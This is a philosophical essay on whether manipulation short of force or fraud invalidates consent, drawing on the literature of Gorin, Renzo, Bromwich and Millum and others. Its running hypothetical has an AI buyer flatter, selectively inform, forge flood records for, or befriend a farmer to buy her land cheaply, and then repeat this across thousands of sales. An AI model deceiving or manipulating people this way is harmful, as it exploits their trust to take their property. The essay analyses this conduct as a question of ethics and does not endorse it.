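# Manipulation and legitimate persuasion in bargaining with superhuman persuaders

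## The question and the terms it needs

People win agreement through reasons, charm, pressure and lies, and much of the ethics and law of agreement is about which of these methods are acceptable. On nearly every view, good reasons leave the other person's agreement free, while force and fraud do not. Manipulation lies somewhere in between. Until recently, philosophers seldom studied it for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that it came up mainly in fields such as medical ethics, because people commonly think it undermines consent. The examples in those fields nearly always involve two humans, such as a doctor and a patient or a salesman and a customer. The problem becomes harder when one party to a bargain can persuade far better than any human. The other party may then agree to terms she would have refused a month earlier, although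 nobody has threatened her or, perhaps, even lied to her. Is her agreement free, and may the stronger party keep what it gains?

### The farm sale

Suppose that a woman owns a farm beside a river. The farm is worth £1.2m to her if it stays dry and £0.4m if it floods. She puts the chance of flooding at 25%, so on average it is worth

0.75 × £1.2m + 0.25 × £0.4m = £1.0m.

A landowner's reservation price, the lowest price she would accept for her land, is £1m. An AI system would pay up to £3m. Any price between the two would leave both better off by their own reckoning, but she sells for £0.8m.

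By her original figures, she has lost £0.2m and the buyer has gained £2.2m. She would have turned that price down at the start, so the buyer must have changed something in her. If only her estimate of the flood risk changed, it must have risen to at least 50%. If only her attachment to the working farm changed, the farm's value to her when dry must have fallen to about £0.93m. If neither changed, she signed for less than the lowest price she should have accepted by her own figures. The buyer could have got her to sign in any of five ways.

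1. It shows her complete flood records, which she can check for herself.
2. It says only true things, but chooses and arranges them to favour a sale. The wet decades get a long treatment and the new embankment a passing mention.
3. It discloses everything, then works on her with flattery, clever framing and a deadline. The deadline is real.
4. It invents the flood records.
5. It talks with her for months, as a friend would, and by the end she no longer wants to farm.

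The contract and the price are the same each time.

### Coercion, rational persuasion, deception and manipulation

Coercion is getting someone to act by force or by threatening to make them worse off. Kiener's *Coercion* contrasts threats with offers, which are proposals to make someone better off if they comply. Whether a proposal would make someone worse off depends on what it is compared with. In a 1969 article that is still influential, Robert Nozick distinguished between what would normally happen and what morality requires. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning one day proposes to spare him in return for some task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with how the slave ought to be treated. Nozick used the comparison that the recipient would prefer, so he counted the proposal as a threat.

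The farm sale involves no threat on either comparison. An owner who says no keeps her farm, which is both what would normally happen and what she has a right to. The deadline in version 3 does not change this, since she is back where she was once the offer lapses. A buyer who proposed to open an upstream sluice and flood her land if she refused would be making a threat. Some philosophers also count certain offers as coercive. Joel Feinberg did so where a person must accept or suffer something unacceptable, as when a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. The farmer has a tolerable alternative, since she can keep a farm worth £1.0m to her. So none of the five versions is coercive on the standard accounts, and whatever may be wrong with the versions must be something other than coercion.

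Rational persuasion is influence by reasons and evidence that the listener can weigh and reject. Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, give an example in which Elizabeth wants Miguel to join her on a ten-mile run and points out that the marathon he has entered is only a month away. She connects what she wants him to do with reasons he already has. Version 1 fits this pattern, because the records bear on a risk the owner already cares about and she can test them. The sale may still turn out badly for her, since she could sell on excellent evidence and the land could then stay dry for thirty years. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, observe that sound persuasion can end in harm when the listener lacks a relevant fact, as when someone follows good advice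 to give a child a nutritious meal but cannot know about the child's allergy.

Deception is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, and version 4 is a clear example. Lying is only one way to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* also counts a doctor who states a grim prognosis in obscure Latin so that the patient will keep hoping. So the buyer in version 2 could be deceiving her even though every sentence is true. Much depends on whether it arranges the truths so that she will form an estimate of the flood risk that it knows is too high.

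Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually find objectionable. Deception generally counts as one form of it, but accounts differ beyond that. Faden and Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986, with Nancy King), used the word for any intentional influence that changes a person's options without coercion, or her view of them without persuasion. Mandava and Millum object that this includes ordinary offers, such as twenty dollars for washing a car. They reserve the word for noncoercive influence that disrespects a person's autonomy, her standing to run her own life. Other accounts define manipulation in terms of bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. Counting all influence other than coercion and rational persuasion as manipulation would include too many harmless things. For example, someone who dresses well for an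 interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes do little to justify, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation.

Version 3 is the clearest candidate for manipulation without deception. The owner believes nothing false about the farm, but flattery and time pressure are no evidence of what it is worth. Mandava and Millum would probably call this motivational manipulation, which means getting someone to act on desires that they would, on reflection, reject as reasons. Their example is a Hare Krishna follower who hands a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation. The passer-by has no interest in supporting the society, but she feels bad about walking on with the flower, so she pays.

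Version 5 is much harder to classify. Writers on free will use "manipulation" to mean the wholesale reprogramming of a mind, through brainwashing or direct interference with the brain, whereas everyday manipulation works through nagging, charm and guilt. Version 5 uses an everyday method, conversation, but its result is closer to reprogramming. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long exchanges with AI systems allow persuasion in steps so small that they sometimes go unnoticed. But friends often change each other's wishes, and a woman who tires of farming over a year of good conversation may have changed her mind without being manipulated.

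The word "intentionally" is hard to apply when the persuader is a machine. An algorithm that tries many messages and keeps whichever sells best could settle on methods that anyone would call manipulative in a human salesman, even though no person chose them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, some philosophers would reply that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as influence that is careless about whether it reveals reasons to the person influenced, and a machine could meet that definition without having any intentions. The AI buyer here picks its methods because they will produce the sale, which is arguably close enough to intention for the definitions to apply.

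### What consent does, and when it works

Consent is an act by which a person gives another a permission or right that the other did not have. *The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd 1996) remarks on how strange this power is, since a nod can remove a barrier to what someone else may do. In an example from *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022), a traveller late for a flight asks to borrow a car and the owner agrees. The owner's agreement removes the duty that the traveller would otherwise have breached by taking the car. Taking it may still be wrong for another reason, for instance if the trip is trivial and the owner's family needs the car.

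A sale uses the same power with more at stake. The farmer gives the buyer not only permission to enter her land but also the right to decide who else can enter, what grows there and whether it remains a farm. If the sale is valid, she then needs the buyer's permission to enter. In their chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp distinguish authorising from mere acquiescence. They describe authorising as using whatever right or power one has to give another person the right to act. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal acquiesces to it but does not authorise it.

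Valid consent is consent that succeeds in giving the permission or right. It is usually thought to require information, competence and voluntariness, a list that comes largely from medical ethics. Faden and Beauchamp reported near-consensus on a slightly longer list of disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself, but argued that it suited hospital rules better than the concept of consent. For example, a physician who undergoes an operation may know all about it without anyone disclosing anything. They instead analysed consent by whether the person acted intentionally, with substantial understanding and substantially free from control by others, and whether she thereby authorised what followed.

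The seller in the farm sale is the same competent adult in every version, so the doubts concern the other two conditions, which are information (versions 2 and 4) and voluntariness (versions 3 and 5).

This analysis depends heavily on the word "substantial". Beauchamp and Childress, in *Respect for Autonomy*, explain that understanding and freedom from control both come in degrees, and that requiring either in full would disqualify nearly every decision. There has to be a threshold, which they would set according to the kind of decision. Where it falls for manipulation is unclear. Faden and Beauchamp held that some manipulation controls a person enough to invalidate her consent and some does not, and Mandava and Millum rightly complain that they gave no criterion for telling the two apart. The lack of a criterion may do little harm in a hospital, where a review board can use its judgement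 on a recruitment script. It matters far more when the persuader can adjust its influence to stay just under any threshold.

### Three questions that people run together

Whether the buyer manipulated the seller, whether it wronged her, and whether the sale is void are separate questions, and people who agree about one often disagree about another. In ordinary talk, a yes to any one of them tends to suggest a yes to the other two, so calling a deal manipulative already implies that someone should undo it.

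A person can manipulate someone without doing wrong, as when a footballer feints to get past an opponent. Consent can also be valid even when it was obtained wrongfully. Mandava and Millum hold that all manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs it, but that only deceptive manipulation invalidates the resulting consent. In the flower example, they therefore think the follower wrongs the passer-by but the society may keep her money. Others would dispute this position, but it is coherent. Kiener notes that even a wrongful threat, such as a threat to break someone's windows, may be too slight to invalidate a contract, because the victim has other ways out, including claiming compensation afterwards.

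The claim that consent can fail when nobody has done anything wrong is more contentious. In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) discuss a case of Tom Dougherty's in which Courtney lets Candace store antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. On Dougherty's theory, her consent is invalid and Candace is blameless. Bromwich and Millum reject the theory, partly because it would make consent invalid in many cases of ordinary regret. Likewise, if the farm's owner sells in version 1 and the river never rises, she may wish she had kept the place, but her regret does not by itself show that the sale was bad.

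"Void" can mean morally void or legally void. Faden and Beauchamp describe Carol, a well-informed nineteen-year-old who agrees to give a kidney to her twin sister in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. Morally, she has fully authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. A court can also enforce an agreement that never morally gave the other side its right. The question about the farm is the moral one of whether the owner really gave the buyer the land, and an answer would be a reason to make the law match it.

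The moral answer can fall between yes and no. Renzo describes a "defective" consent that leaves the recipient owing an apology, compensation or an explanation. He is concerned with a different defect, in which the recipient disregards whether the other person has consented. But the same middle category might suit a sale that stands and still leaves the buyer owing the seller something.

### Superhuman persuaders

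A superhuman persuader is a party that changes minds more reliably than the best human persuaders across most people and subjects. It could still fail with some people, since the definition doesn't require it to get any answer from anybody. A gifted human could carry out each of the five versions of the farm sale, but human con artists fail with most of the people they approach, and human friends can give months to only a few people. A superhuman persuader would seldom be refused, and if it were software, it could hold many of these conversations at once.

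AI systems are the obvious candidates for superhuman persuaders. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-generated content can already influence people as much as human-written content in experiments. El-Sayed and colleagues add that a conversational system can adjust its approach to each reply, and that no human reviews most of what such systems say.

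If an AI system took control of land, money or companies by hacking or by force, nobody would think its position legitimate. Suppose instead that the buyer repeats the farm sale ten thousand times, each time paying four-fifths of what the farm was worth to its owner. It threatens no one, and every owner signs willingly. If their consent was valid, the land now belongs to the buyer, or to whoever runs it, and the former owners have no right to get it back. Otherwise, the farms are still theirs. *When consent doesn't work* (Hyams, 2011) makes a rights-based case that consent's capacity to legitimise has limits, and the buyer's title would depend on limits of this kind. The deeds would not help to find them, since they read the same whether the flood records were genuine or invented.

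## The view that agreement without force or fraud is free

The most permissive of the common views is that an agreement is free unless force or fraud produced it. On this view, a buyer may flatter a seller, hurry her and out-argue her, and her signature still transfers the land. Mandava and Millum come close to this position, since they hold that manipulation invalidates consent only when it is deceptive. In sexual ethics, *Sexual liberalism and seduction* attributes a similar view to some sexual liberals, who claim that nothing is morally wrong with sex that involves no force, no fraud and no advantage taken of a person's desperate circumstances. The paper argues that this is too lenient, because some seduction that meets all three conditions is still presumptively immoral. Someone who holds the force-or-fraud view about consent could accept that conclusion, because her view requires only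 that the other person's agreement was valid.

### The case for the view

People have always differed in how well they persuade, so most bargains have a more persuasive side. A good estate agent gets more for a house than a poor one would, and few people think the buyer is owed the difference. If greater persuasive skill were enough to invalidate an agreement, courts would have to compare the parties' skill before enforcing almost any contract.

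Much of people's influence on one another is also not argument. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people to cooperate and understand each other where reasoning would fail or make things worse. He uses the word broadly enough, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to include calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a social occasion goes more smoothly. He also argues that no feature that makes acts wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation, so manipulation as such cannot be wrong. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, disagrees. He thinks that manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity, and displaces the choices of those whose lives are directly affected. Cohen's argument does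 show that calling the buyer's methods manipulative is not enough to void the sale. But unlike calming a nervous guest, which takes nothing from the guest, the flattery in version 3 costs the owner £0.2m by her own figures.

The persuaded party also still chooses. In an influential 2005 article, *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons*, Sarah Buss argued that the duty not to manipulate or deceive people has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her argument has two parts. First, manipulation does not take away the victim's ability to choose, and typically relies on it. The owner in version 3 reads the contract, thinks it over and signs, and the buyer's flattery works only by influencing that choice. Second, an autonomous person would not rationally reject all manipulative influence, because manipulation and deception are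 pervasive and often benign or even valuable. Buss's main example is romantic love. Courtship often involves, and may even require, a good deal of behaviour that could be called manipulation, and few people would want to do without it.

The same entry offers a reply to each part. Someone with false beliefs may still choose by her own values, but she is less able to get what she has chosen, which is plausibly a loss of autonomy. Pressure short of coercion might compromise her autonomy too. The manipulation that autonomous people would accept in courtship may not be the wrongful kind. The reply about courtship is especially strong when applied to a sale. An owner might accept a general practice of salesmanship because she will use it herself when she next has something to sell, but she gets no such benefit from a buyer whose skill she could never match.

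If choosing is enough for consent, the first part of the argument also implies that fraud leaves consent intact, which a defender of the force-or-fraud view would not want to accept. The owner in version 4, who has read invented flood records, chooses just as much as the owner in version 3. This is no objection to Buss, because she was writing about why manipulation is wrong, not about when consent is valid. But it is a serious problem for anyone who uses her argument to defend flattery and still wants to void a sale based on a lie.

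The remaining reason for leniency is that if an agreement fails whenever someone was talked into a bad choice, somebody has to judge which choices are bad, and that judge may have little idea of what the chooser wants. Sarah Skwire made this objection to the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, whose examples of manipulated customers seemed to her to show contempt for the decisions of poorer people. An official who reversed the farm sale because £0.8m was too little would likewise be replacing the owner's valuation with his own.

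This worry is weaker where only the seller can undo the sale. Contract law commonly gives victims of fraud this choice, letting them keep the bargain or rescind it. A similar rule for flattery would overrule only the buyer. But a buyer who could lose the land whenever the seller regretted the sale would offer less, so sellers whom nobody had manipulated would also get lower prices.

### The quarrel over advertising

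Economists and philosophers had much of this argument decades ago, about advertising. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising the manipulation of consumer desire. He compared its target to a man whom demons fill with a passion sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for chamber pots or orange squash. He argued more broadly that satisfying a want does little good if the producer created it.

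Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that the conclusion does not follow. Nearly all wants beyond the most basic come from other people. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, but that does not make literature unimportant. He also denied that any one producer determines what people want, since each is only one influence among many.

Robert Arrington's 1982 defence of advertising rested more on an empirical claim, that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience or undermines their autonomy. In a 1997 book, Michael Phillips gathered a large body of empirical evidence and concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that its critics vastly overestimate its power.

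Only some of these arguments still apply when the persuader is much better than an advertiser. Arrington and Phillips rely on advertising being weak, so their conclusions apply only to persuaders about as weak. Hayek's point about novels applies to strong persuaders too. In version 5, the owner's wish to stop farming is not worthless merely because she acquired it in conversation. But his other claim assumes that many influences compete, and an owner who spends months talking to one very persuasive buyer may have few other influences.

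### Gibert's claim that the wrong lies in some other right

Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, offers a more exact basis for leniency. On what she calls the Reductive View, manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right that the person has against interference. She rejects the explanation most philosophers give, that manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences a person's reasoning. On her view, manipulation that infringes no other right against interference is not wrong as manipulation, however much it worsens the person's reasoning, though it could still be wrong because of its other bad effects.

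Gibert's evidence includes cases that Parmer (2024) describes and disputes in *Manipulation in Work and Play*. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters, so that the sweaters seem cheap by comparison and he pays more for them than he otherwise would. A lawyer calls a charismatic family man as an expert witness to win over the jury. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, hoping to provoke him into something reckless. In each case one person deliberately makes another's reasoning worse, and Gibert judges that this wrongs nobody. Parmer replies that the ethics of such tactics is very much in dispute. Where the tactics are acceptable, Parmer thinks that the conventions of a competition can explain why, and that manipulation can still be wrong by default outside it.

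Gibert's view is about wrongdoing, and applying it to consent takes a further step. If the buyer's flattery infringes none of the owner's rights, it is hard to see what she could complain of, and so why her agreement should not count. The answer then depends on which rights she has. In one case Gibert discusses, Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue would not want him. Gibert explains the wrong by a right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory that would grant a right against being misled but not one against being manipulated. Recognizing more rights could also make Gibert's view less lenient. Thomas Douglas has recently written of a right against mental interference, and if people have one, Gibert's formula might condemn version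 3.

Massimo Renzo, another of Gibert's critics, argues that the wrong lies in the manipulation itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a manipulator takes over a person's ability to act on reasons and turns it against her, so that her own deliberation serves the manipulator's ends. Renzo regards this as a special way of using someone as a means. His account fits version 3 well, because the buyer needs the owner to deliberate, but badly. It also seems to condemn the saleswoman with her suits, which many people will find too severe. Even if Renzo is right about where the wrong lies, he would need a further argument to show that the owner gets to keep her farm.

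### Why fraud voids consent

Almost everyone who is lenient about persuasion makes an exception for fraud, and the exception needs a reason. The owner in version 4, who is lied to, can refuse the offer just as the owner in version 3 can. If the reason the lie invalidates her agreement also applies to flattery, the force-or-fraud view becomes a stricter view that rules out flattery too.

One explanation is that the deceived person never agreed to what happened. Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, imagines agreeing to let someone put chestnut-brown dye in his hair when the dye is really pink. He gave permission only for brown dye, so he did not consent to the pink. His main subject is sex, where many people regard lies about one's job, natural hair colour or romantic intentions as minor wrongs. He argues that these lies are serious whenever they concern a deal-breaker, a feature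 that would make the other person unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead. In his view, such a lie voids consent however trivial the feature may look to others. His argument rests on the claim that people waive only the rights they intend to waive.

If this explanation worked, it would support the force-or-fraud view by separating lies from flattery. An owner who sells because of invented flood records intends to sell a farm that often floods, which she does not have. A flattered owner who knows all the facts intends to sell the farm she has at the price she gets. But the thesis about intentions covers much more than lies, as the case of Stalin's skis showed. Bromwich and Millum describe what it would require of two people after a successful first date. Each could reasonably suspect that the other would object to something, such as a vote, an old insult or a taste in television, so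 they would have to spend at least an hour going through the possibilities before sex. The thesis would also allow later approval to repair consent that was invalid when given.

Bargaining makes the difficulty worse. The farm's owner might well have refused £0.8m if she had known that the buyer would pay £3m. If not knowing this makes her consent invalid, then consent is invalid even in version 1 and in many ordinary sales, because buyers seldom reveal the most they would pay.

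Jubb (2017), in *Consent and deception*, disputes both Dougherty's conclusion and his explanation. If deception about deal-breakers voids consent to sex, it should void consent everywhere, and Jubb finds this troubling because deception does so much to smooth social life. In a range of non-sexual cases, such deception does not seem to invalidate the consent that people need. Suppose a guest praises his host's cooking, which he dislikes, and she would never have invited him had she known. He has deceived her about a deal-breaker, but hardly anyone would say he is trespassing in her home. Jubb accepts that some sexual deception may still be seriously wrong for a reason other than a failure of consent.

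The dinner guest example is weak evidence about the sale of a farm, where far more is at stake and the law takes even small frauds seriously. But it does show that an explanation based only on deal-breakers is incomplete.

Bromwich and Millum agree with Dougherty that these lies void consent, but they disagree about why. They distinguish what a person must understand in order to consent from what the other party must disclose, and they argue that the fault is in the disclosure, not in the victim's understanding, as Dougherty holds. In their example, Yadira wants fifty dollars from Dashawn. She could threaten to post intimate pictures of him online. Or, knowing he is anxious about refugees, she could tell him she is collecting for refugee children and then keep the money. Either way, she controls his decision and has no right to. On their account, a lie therefore invalidates consent when it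 conceals a fact that would have changed the victim's decision and the liar has reason to believe it would.

On this account, innocent ignorance does not invalidate consent. Candace knew no more than Courtney did about Stalin's skis, so she could not control Courtney's decision, and Courtney's consent is valid. The buyer's silence about its reservation price is a harder case, because the buyer knows a fact that might change the seller's decision. But Bromwich and Millum count silence as deceptive only when it implies something false, as when a doctor lists a drug's side effects but omits a serious one. The buyer's silence implies nothing false, because nobody takes a first offer as a statement of the most the buyer would pay.

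The philosopher Neil Manson argued that deception, like coercion, undermines voluntariness by degrees. On his view, consent would still be valid after a lie about a weak deal-breaker, one that would not have mattered if things had been slightly different. Bromwich and Millum answer that the liar has just as much control whether the deal-breaker is weak or strong. A woman whose lover lied about being married would get no comfort from learning that she would not have minded if her life had gone a little differently.

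Their account extends easily to some selective truth-telling, as the doctor's omission shows. Engineered framing is harder to classify. Suppose the buyer knows that the owner will sign if it praises her judgement, mentions the deadline twice and describes the price as money in hand, and will otherwise refuse. The buyer then controls her decision about as reliably as Yadira controls Dashawn's, but whether that control is illegitimate remains open. Bromwich and Millum say that Yadira has no right to give Dashawn false information, and they derive this from a duty to let people make their own decisions without interference. The two sides disagree about whether flattery counts as interference.

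Bromwich and Millum argue that a threat makes an action involuntary only if it would be unreasonable to expect the person to resist it. A defender of the force-or-fraud view could apply the same test to fraud and persuasion. We can reasonably expect an adult to resist flattery, but not to detect false records that she has no means of checking. This is probably the best available way to distinguish fraud from persuasion, and it matches how people usually think about salesmen. But it assumes that people can resist ordinary persuasion, and most people would not be able to resist a superhuman persuader.

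### The five versions of the farm sale

A defender of this view would accept the sale in version 1. She would reject it in version 4 if the invented records led the seller to agree. In version 2, she would ask whether the arrangement of true facts implied something false. She would probably accept the sale, because the buyer did mention the embankment and sellers know that buyers argue for their own side. She would be less likely to accept it if the buyer had presented its account as a neutral survey of the risk.

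The sale in version 3 also stands, since the owner had every relevant fact about the farm and could have kept it. But flattery can be a lie. Dougherty counts "I like you" among the everyday falsehoods of seduction, and he holds that people can be deceived about each other's mental attitudes as well as about plain facts. If the owner would sell only to someone who loved the farm, and the buyer falsely says it does, the buyer has defrauded her even if it told her the whole truth about the land. Version 5 raises the same problem, because a buyer that talks like a friend may lead her to believe that it is one. If it told her from the start that it wanted the farm, a defender of the view would regard her decision as free, like that of anyone else who gave up farming after long talks with a neighbour.

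### AI systems that gain resources by trade

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument that free exchanges can make very unequal holdings just. In his example, a million basketball fans each pay twenty-five cents to see Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends the season with $250,000. Nozick sees no injustice in the result because the fans were entitled to spend their money as they liked.

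A holder of the force-or-fraud view could say the same of an AI buyer that repeats the farm sale ten thousand times. If every farm is like the first, the owners lose £2bn by their original figures and the buyer gains £22bn. On this view, these totals are not evidence of theft, because the buyer's title to each farm depends on what happened in one conversation. If a human salesman could have obtained valid consent from the same owner with the same words, it is hard to see why it should matter that the speaker is software or is holding thousands of other conversations. A holder of the view could still want the government to tax the buyer heavily or limit how much land it may own, since neither measure implies that the sales were invalid, but she could not say that the former owners have a right to their farms.

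Her exception for fraud might apply to such a buyer more often than to a human one. On Bromwich and Millum's account, a lie voids consent only if the liar has reason to think it conceals a deciding fact. Human salesmen tell plenty of small lies without knowing which ones matter. A superhuman persuader would have a much better idea of which facts would decide each listener's choice, and little reason to tell a lie that made no difference. Most of its lies would therefore invalidate the sale, so even the most permissive view would give good reason to review the transcripts of all ten thousand conversations.

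## The view that manipulation spoils consent by getting around reason

Under a stricter view, the owner's consent is invalid in version 3 as well as version 4. This view holds that an agreement binds a person because it comes from her own judgement, so a buyer who gets around that judgement has not obtained her consent, even if it never lied to her. Many medical ethicists accept some form of this view, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they agree much less about which influences are manipulative. "Getting around reason" can mean several things, and whether the owner's consent was valid depends on which one we choose.

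### Influence that never reaches reason

On the most literal reading, manipulation bypasses reason, meaning that it produces behaviour without any input from the person's deliberation. The usual example is an imaginary cinema that flashes "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience then buys Coke without thinking about it. Subliminal messages, hypnosis and conditioning almost certainly work much less well than people imagine, but if they did work that well, they would be clear cases of manipulation.

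Philosophers have invented purer examples. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) retells Alfred Mele's case of a dean who wants a professor, Beth, to work harder. He hires psychologists who brainwash her, erasing the values that held her back and installing a passion for work. Eric Cave extended the idea to influence through unconscious motives. In his example, a man who doesn't want to see a play stirs up his companion's compulsion to check the stove, so she turns back and they miss the play.

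This definition covers too little. People who charm, flatter or shame their friends expect those friends to deliberate and reach a particular conclusion, so hardly any everyday manipulation bypasses deliberation altogether. In the farm sale too, the owner deliberates in every version except possibly version 5. If the buyer had been warm whenever she complained about farming and cool whenever she praised it, she might have come to dislike the work without asking herself why.

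### Influence that the person does not notice

A more promising definition is that manipulation is hidden influence. The political theorist Alan Ware proposed an early version in 1981, which Noggle (2021) sets out in *Manipulation in Politics*. For A to manipulate B, A must change what B chooses or values, or B's reasons for choosing it. A must do this by restricting or structuring B's alternatives, for instance by withholding information. B must not know or understand how A is affecting the choice. Finally, A must be in a position where we would normally hold a person responsible for the results. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation more simply as influence that its target is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of.

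The definition handles framing well. Gorin describes a ninety-year-old patient, Ms Jackson, who demands an expensive treatment that her doctor thinks is futile and does not intend to give her. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she decides against it. Both statements are true. She hears every word he says but does not notice that his wording determined her decision.

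Open manipulation is a problem for this view. When a teenager nags his parents into buying him a new phone, they know exactly what he is doing. People often recognize a guilt trip and feel guilty anyway. Noggle adds a political example, the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion. Its appeal to fear was obvious, yet it is a stock example of political manipulation.

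Some defenders reply that the manipulator need only hide his intentions, but the teenager does not hide those either. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, mention two better replies. One is to reclassify open pressure as mild coercion. The other is to distinguish knowing something from having it in mind, since a person can know that her date is charming her and still not be thinking about it during the evening. The second reply saves the definition but weakens it, because people forget about almost any influence while it works, so almost any influence would count as hidden.

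With a superhuman persuader, a test based on awareness gives odd results whether or not the influence is disclosed. The buyer in version 3 could tell the owner that it would flatter her and keep mentioning the deadline, and then do both. If she understood the warning and the flattery still worked, nothing would be hidden, but she would still lose the same £0.2m. In version 1, the buyer might choose the order of the flood records and the size of each chart using a model of her mind that no human could follow. She could not easily become aware of that influence, although the records were complete and she could check them all.

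### Influence by anything other than reasons

On Joseph Raz's definition, manipulation leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On the natural reading, it does this by bringing non-rational influences into her deliberation. In Gorin's example, officials who want more power frighten the public through a compliant press and then introduce a bill as a security measure. Frightened people give too much weight to safety, so the bill passes with little opposition. The definition applies even if the officials do all this openly, because it does not depend on what the person notices. It also covers the nagging teenager, who repeats a request a hundred times without giving a new reason.

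This view also counts far too many other kinds of influence as manipulation. Gruesome pictures of smokers' lungs may tell smokers nothing new, but they are not obviously manipulative. People who invoke the Golden Rule ask someone to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end. That appeals to feeling as much as to fact, yet few would call it manipulation.

An obvious way to repair the definition is to count fitting emotions as part of reason. Fear is a sensible response to danger, so a warning that causes the right amount of fear would be rational persuasion. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we would then need to know which emotional appeals are fitting, which is close to the question the definition was meant to answer. Suppose the buyer shows the farm's owner a photograph of a flooded kitchen. It might help her take a 25% risk seriously, or it might make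 the flood feel certain. We would need a separate account of how afraid she ought to be to decide which of these is manipulation.

Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, meant to get people to choose better, object to this definition for a different reason. Some non-rational influence is unavoidable. A doctor must mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a cafeteria must put something at eye level, so they ask why it is wrong to pick the arrangement deliberately. The encyclopedia's reply is an example set on a crowded subway train. Jones cannot avoid bumping into other passengers, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The same reply applies to the farm. The buyer has to describe £0.8m somehow, but that does not excuse choosing "cash in hand" over "a fifth less than you think it is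 worth" to make her sign.

### Manipulation that works through reason

All three definitions assume that a manipulator must bypass, or at least disrupt, the other person's reason. Gorin denies this. In his example, a presidential candidate named Jones needs religious conservatives' votes. He fills his speeches with Scripture, though he doubts that God exists and that Scripture is true. The voters infer that he is like them and vote for him. Jones has manipulated them, and his plan depended on their ability to draw that inference from his speeches.

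A critic could answer that Jones subverts the voters' reason even though he does not bypass it, because they would choose differently if they knew more about him. Gorin therefore looks for manipulation that does not damage reasoning. In one of his cases, Jacques believes that God exists and that life is worth living only if God exists. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques reflects on them carefully, accepts them and kills himself. His reasoning works as it should, given his values.

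Gorin's next case avoids the objection that Jacques had no good reason to die and that James exploited his mistake. Someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To earn your trust, he spends that time giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and facts that are easy to check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If you later read his diary, you would reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along, although everything he had led you to believe was true and well supported. Gorin concludes that people can manipulate others with good reasons and sound arguments.

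In each case, the manipulator cares whether a reason will work, not whether it is good. Gorin later defined manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". A manipulator may give good reasons, but only because they happen to be effective.

The diary case is a persuasive example of manipulation, but it gives little support for voiding agreements. If you had bought a house on that man's excellent advice during the two months, hardly anyone would think the purchase was invalid.

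Massimo Renzo's 2025 account keeps the idea that manipulators use a person's reason, but adds that they must also impair it. The manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The second possibility allows Renzo to include manipulation for a person's own good. If Irving plays on Tonya's guilt to stop her from returning to an abusive partner, Tonya does what she has reason to do, but she does it out of guilt, which is the wrong reason.

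The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks which reasons Renzo and Gorin have in mind, because a person's reasons as she sees them can differ from the reasons there really are. The farm sale shows that this matters. Suppose that in version 4 the true chance of flooding is 60%, though neither party knows it. The farm is then worth

0.4 × £1.2m + 0.6 × £0.4m = £0.72m

to the owner, and selling it for £0.8m is a good decision. Measured by what she had reason to do, the forger has led her to the right choice. Renzo can still condemn the forgery, because she sells on the strength of records that are false. An account that looked only at whether she did the right thing could not.

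### Trickery, pressure and mistakes

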